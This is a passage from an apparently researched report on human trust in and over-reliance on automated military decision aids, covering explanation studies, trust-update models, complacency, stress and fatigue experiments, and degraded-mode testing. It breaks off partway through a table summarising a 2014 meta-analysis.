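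The point about difficulty fits the Australian trainee officers, who made little use of labels on people they could see clearly. Explanations probably also stop helping when the task is too hard. An operator who cannot make out a vehicle in poor video cannot check an explanation that refers to its wheels. Explanations should therefore help most with pictures that are hard to judge at a glance but clear enough to judge on a closer look, provided the operator has time for one. Choosing a plan allows more time than judging a label, which may be part of the reason the experiments on transparent agents for vehicle supervision had encouraging results.

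Turek also described a study of radiologists by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, in which software explained its diagnoses of collapsed lungs by showing similar cases. The radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition. This suggests they had a good mental model of the algorithm, but that isn't enough to catch its mistakes, because a radiologist may know that the algorithm will report a collapsed lung without knowing whether the lung has collapsed.

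User trust rose significantly more when people could also give the system advice than when they only received explanations. The extra trust is an improvement only if the system was reliable enough to justify it.

### Why explanations can increase over-reliance

Bansal and colleagues published a less favourable result in 2021, from an experiment with more than 1,500 people. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that participants who received an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept it, even when it was wrong. People and AI together still did better than the AI alone, so a tester who looked only at the overall score would have seen no sign of this problem.

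This appears to contradict DARPA's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. The difference may be due to the tasks. Alipour's participants had to predict whether the system would fail, so they had reason to search the explanation for signs of trouble, whereas Bansal's participants could accept the system's recommendation. The drone operator is in much the same position as Bansal's participants, because their job is to decide whether the vehicle is a launcher, not to assess the model.

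An explanation can be accurate and still support a wrong label. Suppose the aid labels a timber lorry as a launcher and lists its reasons as a long chassis, several axles and a cylindrical load. An operator who checks the lorry will find all three, but launchers and timber lorries share these features. The operator needs a feature that only launchers have, such as the machinery that raises the missile.

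The operator may also mistake the explanation for a second opinion. It comes from the same model and the same blurred picture as the label, so whatever caused an error in the label may well affect the explanation too. Reading it takes time that the operator could have spent zooming in, and afterwards they may feel they have already checked. The experiments do not establish how much each of these effects contributes. Like the added detail in the Israeli targeting experiment, an explanation may persuade operators without helping them judge whether the label is correct.

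*A Comprehensive Perspective* also cites a study of 60 people in which meaningless explanations made it harder to judge how well a system performed. It cites a survey, too, which found that user studies of explanations were often inconsistent with one another and attributed this mainly to differences in how researchers had run the evaluations.

Language models could make the problem worse. Most of the explanations in the DARPA studies described here were maps, bars, outlines or short sentences, and the programme ended before chatbots came into wide use. A language model can justify a wrong label as fluently as a right one, and its text may not reflect the calculation that produced the label. Operators may find the text easier to read than a coloured map and so less tiring, which would remove a drawback Turek reported, but they could also find it more persuasive when it is wrong. The DARPA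 results do not show which effect would be larger, so a programme that adds written explanations to an aid should run new tests on them.

### Decisions on the aid's mistakes

To find out whether an explanation increases over-reliance, testers have to compare what operators do with and without it when the aid is wrong. Suppose an aid makes 100 yes-or-no judgements, 80 of them right, and three similar groups of operators each see a different display.

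| Display | Right labels accepted, of 80 | Wrong labels accepted, of 20 | Correct decisions, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Label with a persuasive explanation | 76 | 14 | 82 |
| Label with an informative explanation | 68 | 6 | 82 |

Both explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 74 to 82. The persuasive one leads operators to accept more labels of every kind, which helps because most labels are right. If the aid were right only half the time, the same acceptance rates would give about 63 correct decisions in 100 with the persuasive explanation, 65 with no explanation and 78 with the informative one.

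Twenty wrong labels are again too few to detect this. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 70%, testers would need about 93 decisions on wrong labels for each display, or about 465 labels per display if one in five is wrong. Decisions by the same operator tend to be similar, which raises the number needed.

Planting many extra errors would reduce the total number of decisions needed but could make operators unusually careful, so it is better to spread the decisions over more people, such as 31 operators who each see three wrong labels. The errors should also be ones the aid really makes, shown with the explanations it produces for them. If testers write those explanations themselves, they may make the errors too easy or too hard to spot.

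The logs should include how long operators looked at the target before deciding, because an explanation that shortens this time may be replacing the operator's own check. Testers can also ask operators what they believe the aid can do. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), researchers showed 80 people a question-answering system's output with explanations and another 80 the same output without them. They asked both groups whether the system could recognise shapes, colours and materials. Testers could similarly ask drone crews whether the aid can handle dusk, decoys and timber lorries.

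## How trust changes with use

Most of the experiments described so far observed people during a single session. Operators in service may use the same aid for months, and their trust in it and their checking of its output change as they watch it succeed and fail.

### Trust in a pasteurisation plant

Some of the earliest evidence comes from a 1992 study by Lee and Moray of people operating a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant that sometimes had faults. The operators could leave control to the automation or take over by hand. In the model Lee and Moray fitted to the results, trust at any moment depends on trust a moment earlier, how well the task is going and whether the automation has just failed. A failure therefore lowers trust for some time after the automation starts working again.

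Lee and Moray thought that operators considered both their trust in the automation and their ability to control the plant themselves when deciding whether to use it. A drone operator with modest trust in the aid might therefore accept its labels in haze, when they think they see less well, and ignore them at noon. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, covers four experiments with a simulated plant that recorded operators' ratings of trust and self-confidence and their choice of control.

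In 1996 Muir and Moray reported a high correlation between operators' trust in automation and their use of it, and found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more. The Army's 17 aviators showed no detectable link between stated trust and use, but they had only four five-minute trials to form an opinion.

### Complacency after twenty minutes

Reduced monitoring matters only if operators then miss something. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether they do, using 40 people who flew a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. The researchers recorded how many of the malfunctions it missed were caught by the participants.

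For some participants, the automated routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For the others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of the automation's failures than those with alternating reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference.

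An ordinary test schedule can hide this effect. Testers often change the weather, terrain or enemy tactics every few minutes to cover more conditions, which makes the aid's reliability vary much as it did for the more watchful participants. Operators would also be at their best in a test that gave them nothing to do except watch the aid. The effect took about 20 minutes to appear, which is as long as the Army aviators' four trials combined.

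### A simple updating model

A short formula captures much of how trust rises and falls. Let *a* stand for the operator's good experiences with the aid and *b* for the bad ones, and define trust as

trust = a ÷ (a + b)

Suppose *a* and *b* both start at 2, each success adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds 5 to *b* because people react more strongly to failures.

| Point in time | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
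| Before first use | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After 20 successes | 22 | 2 | 0.92 |
| After one failure | 22 | 7 | 0.76 |
| After 10 more successes | 32 | 7 | 0.82 |

The failure lowers trust by 0.16, whereas the success just before it raised trust by less than 0.004. It would take 55 successes in a row to bring trust back to 0.92. If the first failure came after 100 successes instead of 20, trust would fall only from 0.98 to 0.94. A crew that had long seen the system work without error would therefore lose much less trust after the same error than a crew in its first week.

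Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model of this form. They treat trust as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, and use its average, *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), as the prediction. The starting values and the weights of a success and a failure differ from person to person, so the 1 and 5 above are only an example. If w_s and w_f are the two weights and r is the aid's reliability, trust eventually settles at:

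r·w_s ÷ (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

If successes have a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 5, trust settles at 0.95 for an aid that is right 99% of the time and at 0.64 for one that is right 90% of the time. The second figure does not prove under-trust, because a rating of 0.64 is not an estimate that the aid will be right 64% of the time.

### How well the model fits people

Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission. The participants controlled four drones with a joystick and looked for threats in the drones' pictures, with help from alerts that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. They reported their trust after every trial. The researchers gave the model a participant's first ten reports and every tenth report after that, along with the record of which alerts had been right, and had it predict the remaining reports.

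Guo and Yang's model predicted trust with an average error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a model of Lee and Moray's type and 0.139 for a third model. However, Guo and Yang had altered the other two models to use only the drones' performance, so those models might be more accurate with the data on operators' behaviour that they normally use. For most participants, failures affected trust more than successes did.

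Guo and Yang attribute part of the advantage to the shape of the curve. In a linear model, such as the one in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), the effect of a failure does not shrink with experience. Most of the 39 participants' ratings changed a lot at first and then settled.

The model does not fit everyone. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into "Bayesian decision makers", who followed the pattern, "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed very low whatever the drones did. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) reports the same three types in another task. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found them again among 130 people using a less reliable threat detector, which was right 62% to 70% of the time. Of these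 people, 91 were Bayesian decision makers, 25 were disbelievers and 14 were oscillators, so about three in ten did not fit the pattern.

Chung and Yang also predicted a person's type from seven traits, such as neuroticism and expectations of the technology, with 70% accuracy. That is a poor basis for screening crews, because calling all 130 people Bayesian decision makers would have been equally accurate, with 91 correct.

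Two 2025 experiments with robots show the same rise and fall in trust, followed by a recovery that the formula leaves out. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a construction robot was 65.3 before people worked with it and 76.5 after it delivered material successfully. Trust dropped sharply when the robot failed, then rose to 65.6 after it apologised and displayed a sad face, recovering 44% of the loss. In a second task, trust climbed to 74.2, fell to 54.1 after another failure and recovered to only 61.0, below its starting level.

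In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot breached the trust of two groups of 19 people. The group that received an explanation ended with an average trust score of 7.89, nearly back to its earlier level, while the other group ended at 6.21. In the formula, only successes can rebuild trust, but these results suggest that an explanation can too. That helps the manufacturer but is risky for a crew, because an explanation does not make the next output more reliable.

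Trust can also pass from one operator to another. *TIP* (2023) extends the formula to teams, so that when a colleague reports how much they trust a robot, the listener compares the report with their own view and adjusts *a* and *b*. The model assumes that teammates report truthfully. A new crew member could therefore start with high trust in an aid they have never used.

### Failures that operators do not see

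In these experiments, participants quickly learned whether the machine had been right. Chung and Yang's participants saw the true answer after every ten-second trial, and Guo and Yang assume immediate feedback in their model. A drone crew that reports a launcher may never learn whether the vehicle was one, and is likely to count an unnoticed error as a success.

Unnoticed errors can considerably raise the level of trust the formula predicts. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, and the weights are 1 for a correct answer and 5 for an error. If the crew notices every error, its trust settles at 0.64. If it notices one error in five, the aid seems to be right 98% of the time, and trust settles at 0.91. Muir and Moray found that operators who trust automation more also monitor it less, so they probably notice fewer of its errors, which would raise their trust further.

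Rare failures cause a similar problem in tests, even if the crew notices every failure. If each use of an aid has an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Uses by one crew | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

If an aid fails 1% of the time, about six crews in ten would finish a 50-use trial without a failure. Their trust ratings would reflect only use of an aid that had worked every time, and the test would not show how they behave after a failure. Those crews also could not tell whether the aid was reliable, because one that fails 5% of the time still gets through 50 uses without a failure in about one trial in 13. If a crew notices only half of the first aid's errors, its chance of seeing at least one in 50 uses drops from about 40% to 22%.

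Averaging the crews' ratings hides the difference between crews that have had a failure and crews that haven't. In the formula, a crew with 50 successes has a trust of 0.96, while one with 49 successes and a failure halfway through has a trust of 0.88.

### Fighter pilots and automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-known military evidence on trust over longer use concerns the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS). When a crash is imminent, for instance because the pilot has fainted under high acceleration, the system takes control, steers the aircraft away from the ground, and then hands control back. The US Air Force began installing it across its F-16 fleet in 2013. By 2016 it had saved four pilots, including one who lost consciousness during a training flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*. Because pilots can switch the system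 off, it can protect them only if they trust it enough to leave it on.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. The pilots cared most that the system did not take over when it wasn't needed. To measure this before they finished the design, its developers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The time between that point and the last moment the aircraft could still clear the ground is the "nuisance budget". If it is 1.5 seconds, the system must start its recovery within that time to avoid annoying the pilot. The pilots also valued the system's record in tests, its familiar pull-up manoeuvre and two arrows on the display that move together as a recovery approaches.

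Concern about false alarms is understandable, because they are the only failures most pilots could learn from. An unnecessary recovery can reduce a pilot's trust in the system, but a pilot whom the system fails to save cannot report the failure. In a survey of 142 operational fighter pilots, only about 12% had ever experienced an activation, so most had formed their opinion of the system from training and other pilots' stories.

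*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year of interviews with F-16 pilots who had the system in their own aircraft. The pilots generally trusted it appropriately. They remained healthily sceptical, gave weight to the lives it had saved and tended to blame its faults on hardware. Blaming hardware can protect trust in sound software, but it would mislead a drone crew that blamed a dirty lens for wrong labels when the real cause was a lack of dusk images in the model's training data.

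The interviews also pointed to a possible form of over-reliance that a trust questionnaire would miss. Ho and colleagues found that the arrows could change how pilots fly on operations. Lyons and colleagues had already worried that pilots might use the arrows to fly closer to the ground, or begin to treat the system as a combat tool. The interviews can only suggest this. Showing whether pilots now fly lower would require flight recordings from before and after the system was introduced.

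Results from other studies of military operators are less clear. Grindley surveyed 38 drone operators and found that those with at least 100 hours in crewed aircraft rated their drone systems less trustworthy than the others did, although both groups were similarly inclined to trust automation in general. The survey compared different people at one time, so it does not show that experience made anyone more sceptical.

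PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment in which pilots worked with several drones, one of them unreliable. Their distrust of the faulty drone did not spread to the others, though Lyons, one of the researchers, cautioned that the finding needs replication. Continuing to trust the other drones is reasonable if the fault is specific to one drone, such as a bad sensor, but if they all run the same model, an error by one is evidence about the others.

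There is much less evidence on long-term use of newer AI aids. The 2025 robot experiments ended soon after the failure, and Mezzacappa and colleagues had analysed little of the material from their month with soldiers when they published.

### Whether complacency is a fault

Researchers disagree about why operators stop checking. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that attention plays the central role. They found complacency in both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The West Point researchers took a more hopeful view of their cadets' results.

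One argument for the operators is that checking a good aid less often can be a sensible use of time. If an aid is wrong once in 100 uses and each check takes 20 seconds, a crew that checks every use spends about 33 minutes for each error it finds. That is worthwhile if the error would have led to a strike on a timber lorry, but not if it would only have pointed a second camera at an empty field. On this view, a low detection rate does not prove that operators are at fault. Testers would also have to work out how much checking the job requires and show that operators did less.

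The 1993 experiments offer evidence for both sides. Participants caught failures well when they had nothing else to do, so their difficulty came from dividing their attention, as busy operators must. But some participants in the constant condition worked with automation that consistently performed badly, which gave them good reason to watch it closely. The constant condition as a whole still did worse than the variable one, which suggests that steady performance dulls monitoring even when reliability is too low to justify it.

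People can also stop paying attention even when they know they shouldn't. According to Kahn and colleagues, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot shortly before its first fatal accident in the United States. He wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls, though he knew this was not a recommended use. He seems to have slipped into this without weighing the risk against the benefit.

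Operators may miss rare errors because they are saving effort or because their attention drifts, and the remedy depends on which. If they are saving effort, telling them the possible consequences of an error may be enough. If their attention drifts, they need fewer competing tasks or a display that draws their eyes back. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tried the second approach during live combat manoeuvres, with autonomous agents that only appeared to be flying the aircraft. A system that helped participants divide their attention improved their task performance, increased their trust and reduced their workload.

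### Tests that last long enough

Testers who want to see the first-failure effect have to plant the failure, because a good aid may not produce one in time. They can have each crew use the aid for a long, steady run, well beyond 20 minutes, alongside its other normal duties, and then introduce one wrong output of a kind the aid actually makes. By randomly assigning crews to get the error early or late, they can see whether a longer run without errors makes crews slower to notice one.

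Each crew can have only one first failure, so this design needs many crews. If ten of 20 crews catch the error, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Planting more errors in each crew's run would add data only about later failures.

The test should also continue after the failure. Testers can count the correct outputs the crew rejects over the next 50 or 100 uses and measure how long the crew takes to return to its earlier level of checking. A crew that switches the aid off after one error has a different problem from one that carries on as before, although both may have caught the error.

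Sessions on several days would show whether trust settles, and testers would not need to ask about trust often. In Guo and Yang's data, the error in predicting trust was 0.059 with a report every two trials, 0.072 with one every ten, and 0.085 with one every 25. One quick rating every ten uses would interrupt crews much less than a rating after each label. Testers would still need a log of what the crew checked.

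Follow-up after fielding can reveal failures that tests were too short to include. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes how the Air Force combined interviews with a large survey for Auto-GCAS. The Air Force's test squadron also continued to test fixes for problems found in the field. For a labelling aid, the equivalent would be to sample labels from real missions, have analysts establish which were right, and compare the results with the labels crews accepted. Interviews would collect the stories that new operators hear about the aid before they use it.

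Software updates are a reason to repeat this work. Guo and Yang's model assumes that a machine's ability stays constant, and an experienced crew may assume the same. Suppose a crew has seen 198 successes and 2 failures, which gives a trust of 0.94 in the formula. An update then makes the aid fail 10% of the time. After 50 more uses with 5 noticed failures, the formula gives a trust of 0.87, compared with 0.64 for a new crew that has seen only those 50 uses. Real crews may react faster than the formula predicts, especially if someone tells them about the update. Retests after an update should include crews who knew the old version, because they are the most likely to trust the updated aid too much.

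## Testing under stress, fatigue and time pressure

A crew may learn over several months when to check its aid, then behave differently when rushed, frightened or short of sleep. Lack of time has the simplest effect, because every check takes seconds that the operator may not have. In one visual-search experiment, people had to uncover an image piece by piece and decide within 5 or 10 seconds whether it contained a threatening object. When it did not, those with 5 seconds uncovered less of the image before answering.

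Threat can narrow attention. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, give the example of an aircraft heading straight for a ship, which can cause "task fixation" in the officer handling it. The effect on reliance depends on what the operator focuses on. A drone operator who fixates on one labelled vehicle might check that label closely but miss a correct alert about another vehicle.

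Tired people react more slowly and make quick judgements less well. UT Austin's *Sleep Deprivation Negatively Affects Split-Second Decision Making, Study Shows* (2009) describes a test of 49 West Point cadets, 21 of whom went without sleep between two sessions a day apart. Sleep loss impaired the rapid sorting that soldiers need to tell an enemy from a civilian. Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes a laboratory study at Washington State University in which sleep loss reduced people's ability to adapt to the unexpected. An operator needs that ability when a previously reliable aid starts to fail. But neither study included an aid, so they are better evidence that tired operators need help than that they rely on it too much.

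### The Navy's TADMUS programme

After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, a congressional investigation suggested that emotional stress might have contributed. The US Navy then started Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme on how stress affects anti-air crews and how training and better displays could help. Hutchins and colleagues also trace the programme to the attack on the frigate USS Stark, whose captain lost some of his crew after holding fire on an approaching aircraft he did not think was a threat. Making captains slower to fire would therefore not have been enough.

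The researchers placed crews in a simulated combat information centre, the room from which officers direct a ship's defence. In the scenarios, which were peacekeeping missions near a coast, crews had to deal with many aircraft in a short time. Much of the information was ambiguous. Officers generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as more suspicious, but many aircraft fly between those heights. There are about a dozen such clues to an aircraft's identity and intentions, and two or three are rarely enough to determine either.

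In early tests with existing equipment, even experienced officers sometimes lost awareness of the situation. They confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and stuck to their first judgement of an aircraft after new information arrived. The track-number and altitude errors closely resemble those that investigators and historians have suggested occurred aboard the Vincennes.

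*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the displays that the TADMUS programme built. One plotted an aircraft's altitude and distance over time, so that nobody had to remember whether it was climbing. Another showed the planned responses on a timeline and marked those the crew had already carried out. A third listed the evidence for and against the system's assessment of an aircraft, along with the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. The designers aimed to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers.

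Eight expert teams then each worked through four scenarios, two with the new displays and two without, in a balanced order. The researchers compared the aircraft and ships each team considered most important with the choices of five independent experts. With the displays, teams identified significantly more of the critical aircraft and ships early and midway through a scenario, but not late in it, when the threats may have become obvious anyway. They were also more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats. They did not issue more warnings or aim their radar at more aircraft, steps that can provoke a pilot who means no harm.

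With the displays, crews also exchanged less sensor data by voice and had less need to clarify an aircraft's speed or altitude. This would probably have helped on the Vincennes, where the display was right and the spoken reports were wrong. But with an aid that sometimes mislabels aircraft, less talk could mean that fewer people question the label.

Each team served as its own comparison, so this is good evidence that the displays helped busy experts. It is weaker evidence about stress, because all four scenarios were demanding and the researchers could not establish whether the displays helped more under pressure than in calm conditions. They also did not report how often crews accepted a wrong assessment from the system.

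The programme's final experiment involved 96 officers in 16 six-person teams. Eight teams received training in decision-making and teamwork and used new displays for the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons. The other eight used ordinary equipment. *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002) reports that the combination of training and displays improved decisions. The design cannot separate the effects of the two, and the researchers could not assign teams at random. Their method of combining each team's performance with its members' workload ratings is useful for stress tests, because a team that keeps up only through extreme effort has little capacity left for the next raid.

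### Time pressure and the quality of the aid

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more. This improved the combined performance of person and aid when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was not.

The same change in behaviour can have both effects. Suppose an operator with enough time checks 60 of every 100 labels and is right on 85% of those, whatever the aid said. When rushed, the operator checks only 20 and is right on 70% of them. In both cases, the operator accepts the remaining labels.

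| Aid's accuracy | Correct decisions with enough time | Correct decisions when rushed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 89 | 90 |
| 60% | 75 | 62 |

If testers used only the reliable aid, rushing the operator would appear to do no harm. They therefore need to combine time pressure with conditions where the aid performs poorly, such as dusk or rain for the drone aid.

In earlier work, people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while people under time pressure followed it and did at least as well as the aid. A later experiment, reported in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, suggests that time pressure has this benefit only when the target is hard to find.

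Time pressure can also affect whether operators ask for automated help. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who matched missiles to missions in a simulated strike plan. They could do this by hand or ask software for a workable but usually imperfect answer. They had five minutes in the calm scenario. In the time-pressure scenario, an order reversing the priorities arrived after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again.

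Participants had about twice the odds of using the software more often in the second scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), and the quality of the plans did not differ significantly. But the new order also created a second planning task, so participants might have used the software more often even without a tight deadline. Several said afterwards that they should have used it after the order changed but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. The participant with the best result under pressure accepted the software's plan and then reassigned two missiles.

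### Tired operators who checked more

In an experiment with 32 engineering students, sleepy operators did not save effort by accepting whatever an aid told them, although researchers had reason to expect that they would. The students supervised a simulated life-support system that developed faults, and the aid diagnosed each fault. For half of the students, the aid also carried out the repair once they approved it.

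Every student worked one session by day and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The readings needed to check a diagnosis stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, so the log recorded which readings each student had checked. The aid was right 36 times across the two sessions and then gave one wrong diagnosis. Half of the students received the wrong diagnosis by day and half at night.

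| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary readings checked | 92% | 97% |
| Time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The seven who followed the wrong diagnosis by day had checked about 62% of the necessary readings for that fault, while the other nine had checked all of them. At night, the students apparently knew that they were impaired and took more care. But this extra care came with higher workload ratings and slower responses to a side task, in which they had to confirm a communications link. A drone crew might likewise check every label at 4 a.m. but miss radio calls.

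The result is fairly strong for such a small experiment, but the true error rates could be anywhere from about 20% to 70% by day and from near zero to 30% at night. The conditions also favoured careful checking. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could be wrong, the work was fairly light, and an alarm signalled every fault. A tired sentry who has to notice a drone without an alarm has a different task. At night, the students had been awake for a long time and were also working during the hours when the body is least alert, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

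### Stressed officers and an unreliable adviser

In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf (2023) tested the effects of stress without a deadline on 80 people at the Naval Postgraduate School, 75 of them on active duty. Half went through the Trier Social Stress Test, a 15-minute procedure in which people are judged by others and have little control over events. The rest went through a mild version. Participants then predicted the next number in a sequence 100 times, with advice from two AI partners. They were told that both partners were about 90% reliable, but one was right only 60% of the time.

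McGuire and Bernkopf counted reliance only when a participant first disagreed with the AI and then switched to its answer. Participants relied more on the better AI partner, and stress had no significant effect on reliance overall. But stressed participants reported more trust in both partners, so researchers using only a questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that stress changed reliance.

All participants in this experiment earned 40 cents for each correct answer, but only half knew it, and knowing mattered more than stress. Those who knew judged the better partner's reliability more accurately. Crews with no stake in a test's result may therefore learn less about an aid than they would in service. Among the men who did not know about the payment, those under stress relied less on the better partner. This was one result among several for a subgroup, so it needs repeating before anyone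 bases training on it.

### Reproducing the conditions

Testers can increase time pressure by adding events, as the TADMUS scenarios did, or by shortening the deadline, as in the strike-planning experiment. Both methods leave less time for each decision, but extra events also give operators more to remember. Recording the time available for each decision makes trials easier to compare.

Testers need to script competing radio traffic. In the final TADMUS experiment, team members talked over headsets while role players read prepared messages, so every team faced the same events. If the role players had improvised, one team might have done better simply because it heard fewer interruptions.

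Testers reproduce sustained operations by keeping a unit working through the night and having it use the aid at set times. They need to control when people wake, which the sleep-loss experimenters did with a motion sensor. Testers can add physical exertion by having soldiers march with a load or run between positions before they use the aid. Sweat, breathlessness and a shaking screen may matter as much as tired judgement, especially if the aid is on a hand-held tablet.

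The Department of Defense's 2024 manual requires testers to combine live equipment with two kinds of simulation to explore failures safely. In "virtual" simulation, real people operate simulated equipment, and in "constructive" simulation, the computer simulates both the forces and their equipment. A real drone crew could fly over a range with two real lorries while a computer adds 40 more vehicles and a jammed data link to its screens. Testers can then plant a wrong label during the busiest minute without endangering anyone on the ground.

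### Checking that the stress was real

A harder scenario is not necessarily more stressful. In one experiment on training tactical teams, the level of stress had no conclusive effect on performance. Testers need a separate measure of strain to tell whether a crew coped well or was never under much pressure. Boussemart and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty in their own result, since the deadline may not have been severe enough to affect the plans.

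Researchers can check whether participants were stressed by measuring cortisol, a hormone that the body releases under stress. McGuire and Bernkopf took five saliva samples and found significantly higher cortisol in the stressed group in the last two, when they expected the response to appear. That group's scores on an anxiety questionnaire also rose by almost 10 points on average, while the other group's scores did not change significantly. These checks make the finding that stress did not change reliance more credible.

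Cortisol also depends on the time since waking, so no session began before noon, and participants avoided food, smoking and exercise for an hour beforehand. The exercise rule is hard to apply in a field trial, where soldiers may have just climbed a hill. The climb may raise their cortisol whether or not the mission worries them, so testers should take the baseline after the climb but before the mission begins.

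A short reference task measures fatigue more directly. In the sleep-loss experiment, average reaction time on a simple test was 309 milliseconds at night and 293 by day, and the slowest tenth of reactions took 446 milliseconds at night, compared with 417 by day. Such a test can also identify the people whom fatigue affects most. In a study of simulated spacecraft docking, those whose reactions slowed most after sleep loss also tended to lose the most docking accuracy.

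### What a trial leaves out

Ethics rules limit how much strain testers can impose, which keeps most experiments mild. An ethics board approved the Naval Postgraduate School experiment, and participants gave consent before it began. Afterwards the researchers explained the full design and asked again for permission to use the data, which one person refused. Performance after one night without sleep is also a poor guide to performance after a week of broken sleep, because people who can compensate for a few hours by trying harder may not be able to keep it up.

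Laboratory stress comes largely from being judged, which is probably closer to the stress of briefing a senior officer than to that of waiting for a missile. Fear for one's life might make an operator seize on the decision aid's first answer, or distrust anything they have not seen for themselves. Taking more cortisol samples in laboratory tests will not show which is more likely, because the participants do not fear for their lives.

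Participants also expect something to go wrong. Officers in a simulated air-defence experiment know that some of the aircraft are likely to be threats, and the students in the sleep-loss experiment had explicit instructions to check the aid. Both groups are probably more alert than a crew on an uneventful patrol. Crews are less likely to expect a planted error if the exercise has another main purpose, such as practising a convoy escort. Testers would need an ethics board to approve the concealment and would have to tell the crew afterwards.

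## Testing with the aid switched off

Crews in the stress experiments always had an aid, whether good or bad. In service, operators can lose the aid mid-mission because a server crashes or an enemy jams a radio link, and then have to do the whole job themselves. A degraded-mode test measures how well they do it.

### Bainbridge's argument

The usual starting point is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on industrial process control. Bainbridge argued that designers often automate because they think operators are unreliable, yet leave operators the tasks they could not automate and expect them to take over when the automation fails. Failures usually happen in unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. But the automation has removed the practice that maintains that skill.

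Physical control skills fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with few actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots and corrects, then can't tell whether the plant is faulty or the adjustment was clumsy. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because people find it harder to recall what they seldom use.

Operators also need a picture of what is happening now, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A drone operator who has accepted labels for an hour may still recognise a launcher when the labels disappear, but not know which stretch of road nobody has searched.

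Bainbridge reported concern that the automated plants of the time, which were run by former manual operators, relied on skills that later operators would not have. Drone operators who join after the aid arrives may likewise never learn to search without it, so a test of today's experienced crews could overstate how well the unit will search unaided in five years.

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. The most reliable systems may need the most training, since their operators get the least practice at work. Her argument is supported by research on process operators, but it does not establish how quickly or how much operators' skills fade.

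### Taking over after a failure

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris reported an experiment on how people take over when automation fails. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise, and then made it fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The amount of control people had kept over the task strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was that people had shifted from working out the answer to passively receiving it.

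Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 such experiments in 2014. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, so they could rank its conditions from less to more automated and test whether results rose or fell with the ranking. They measured this with Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to +1.

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
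|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
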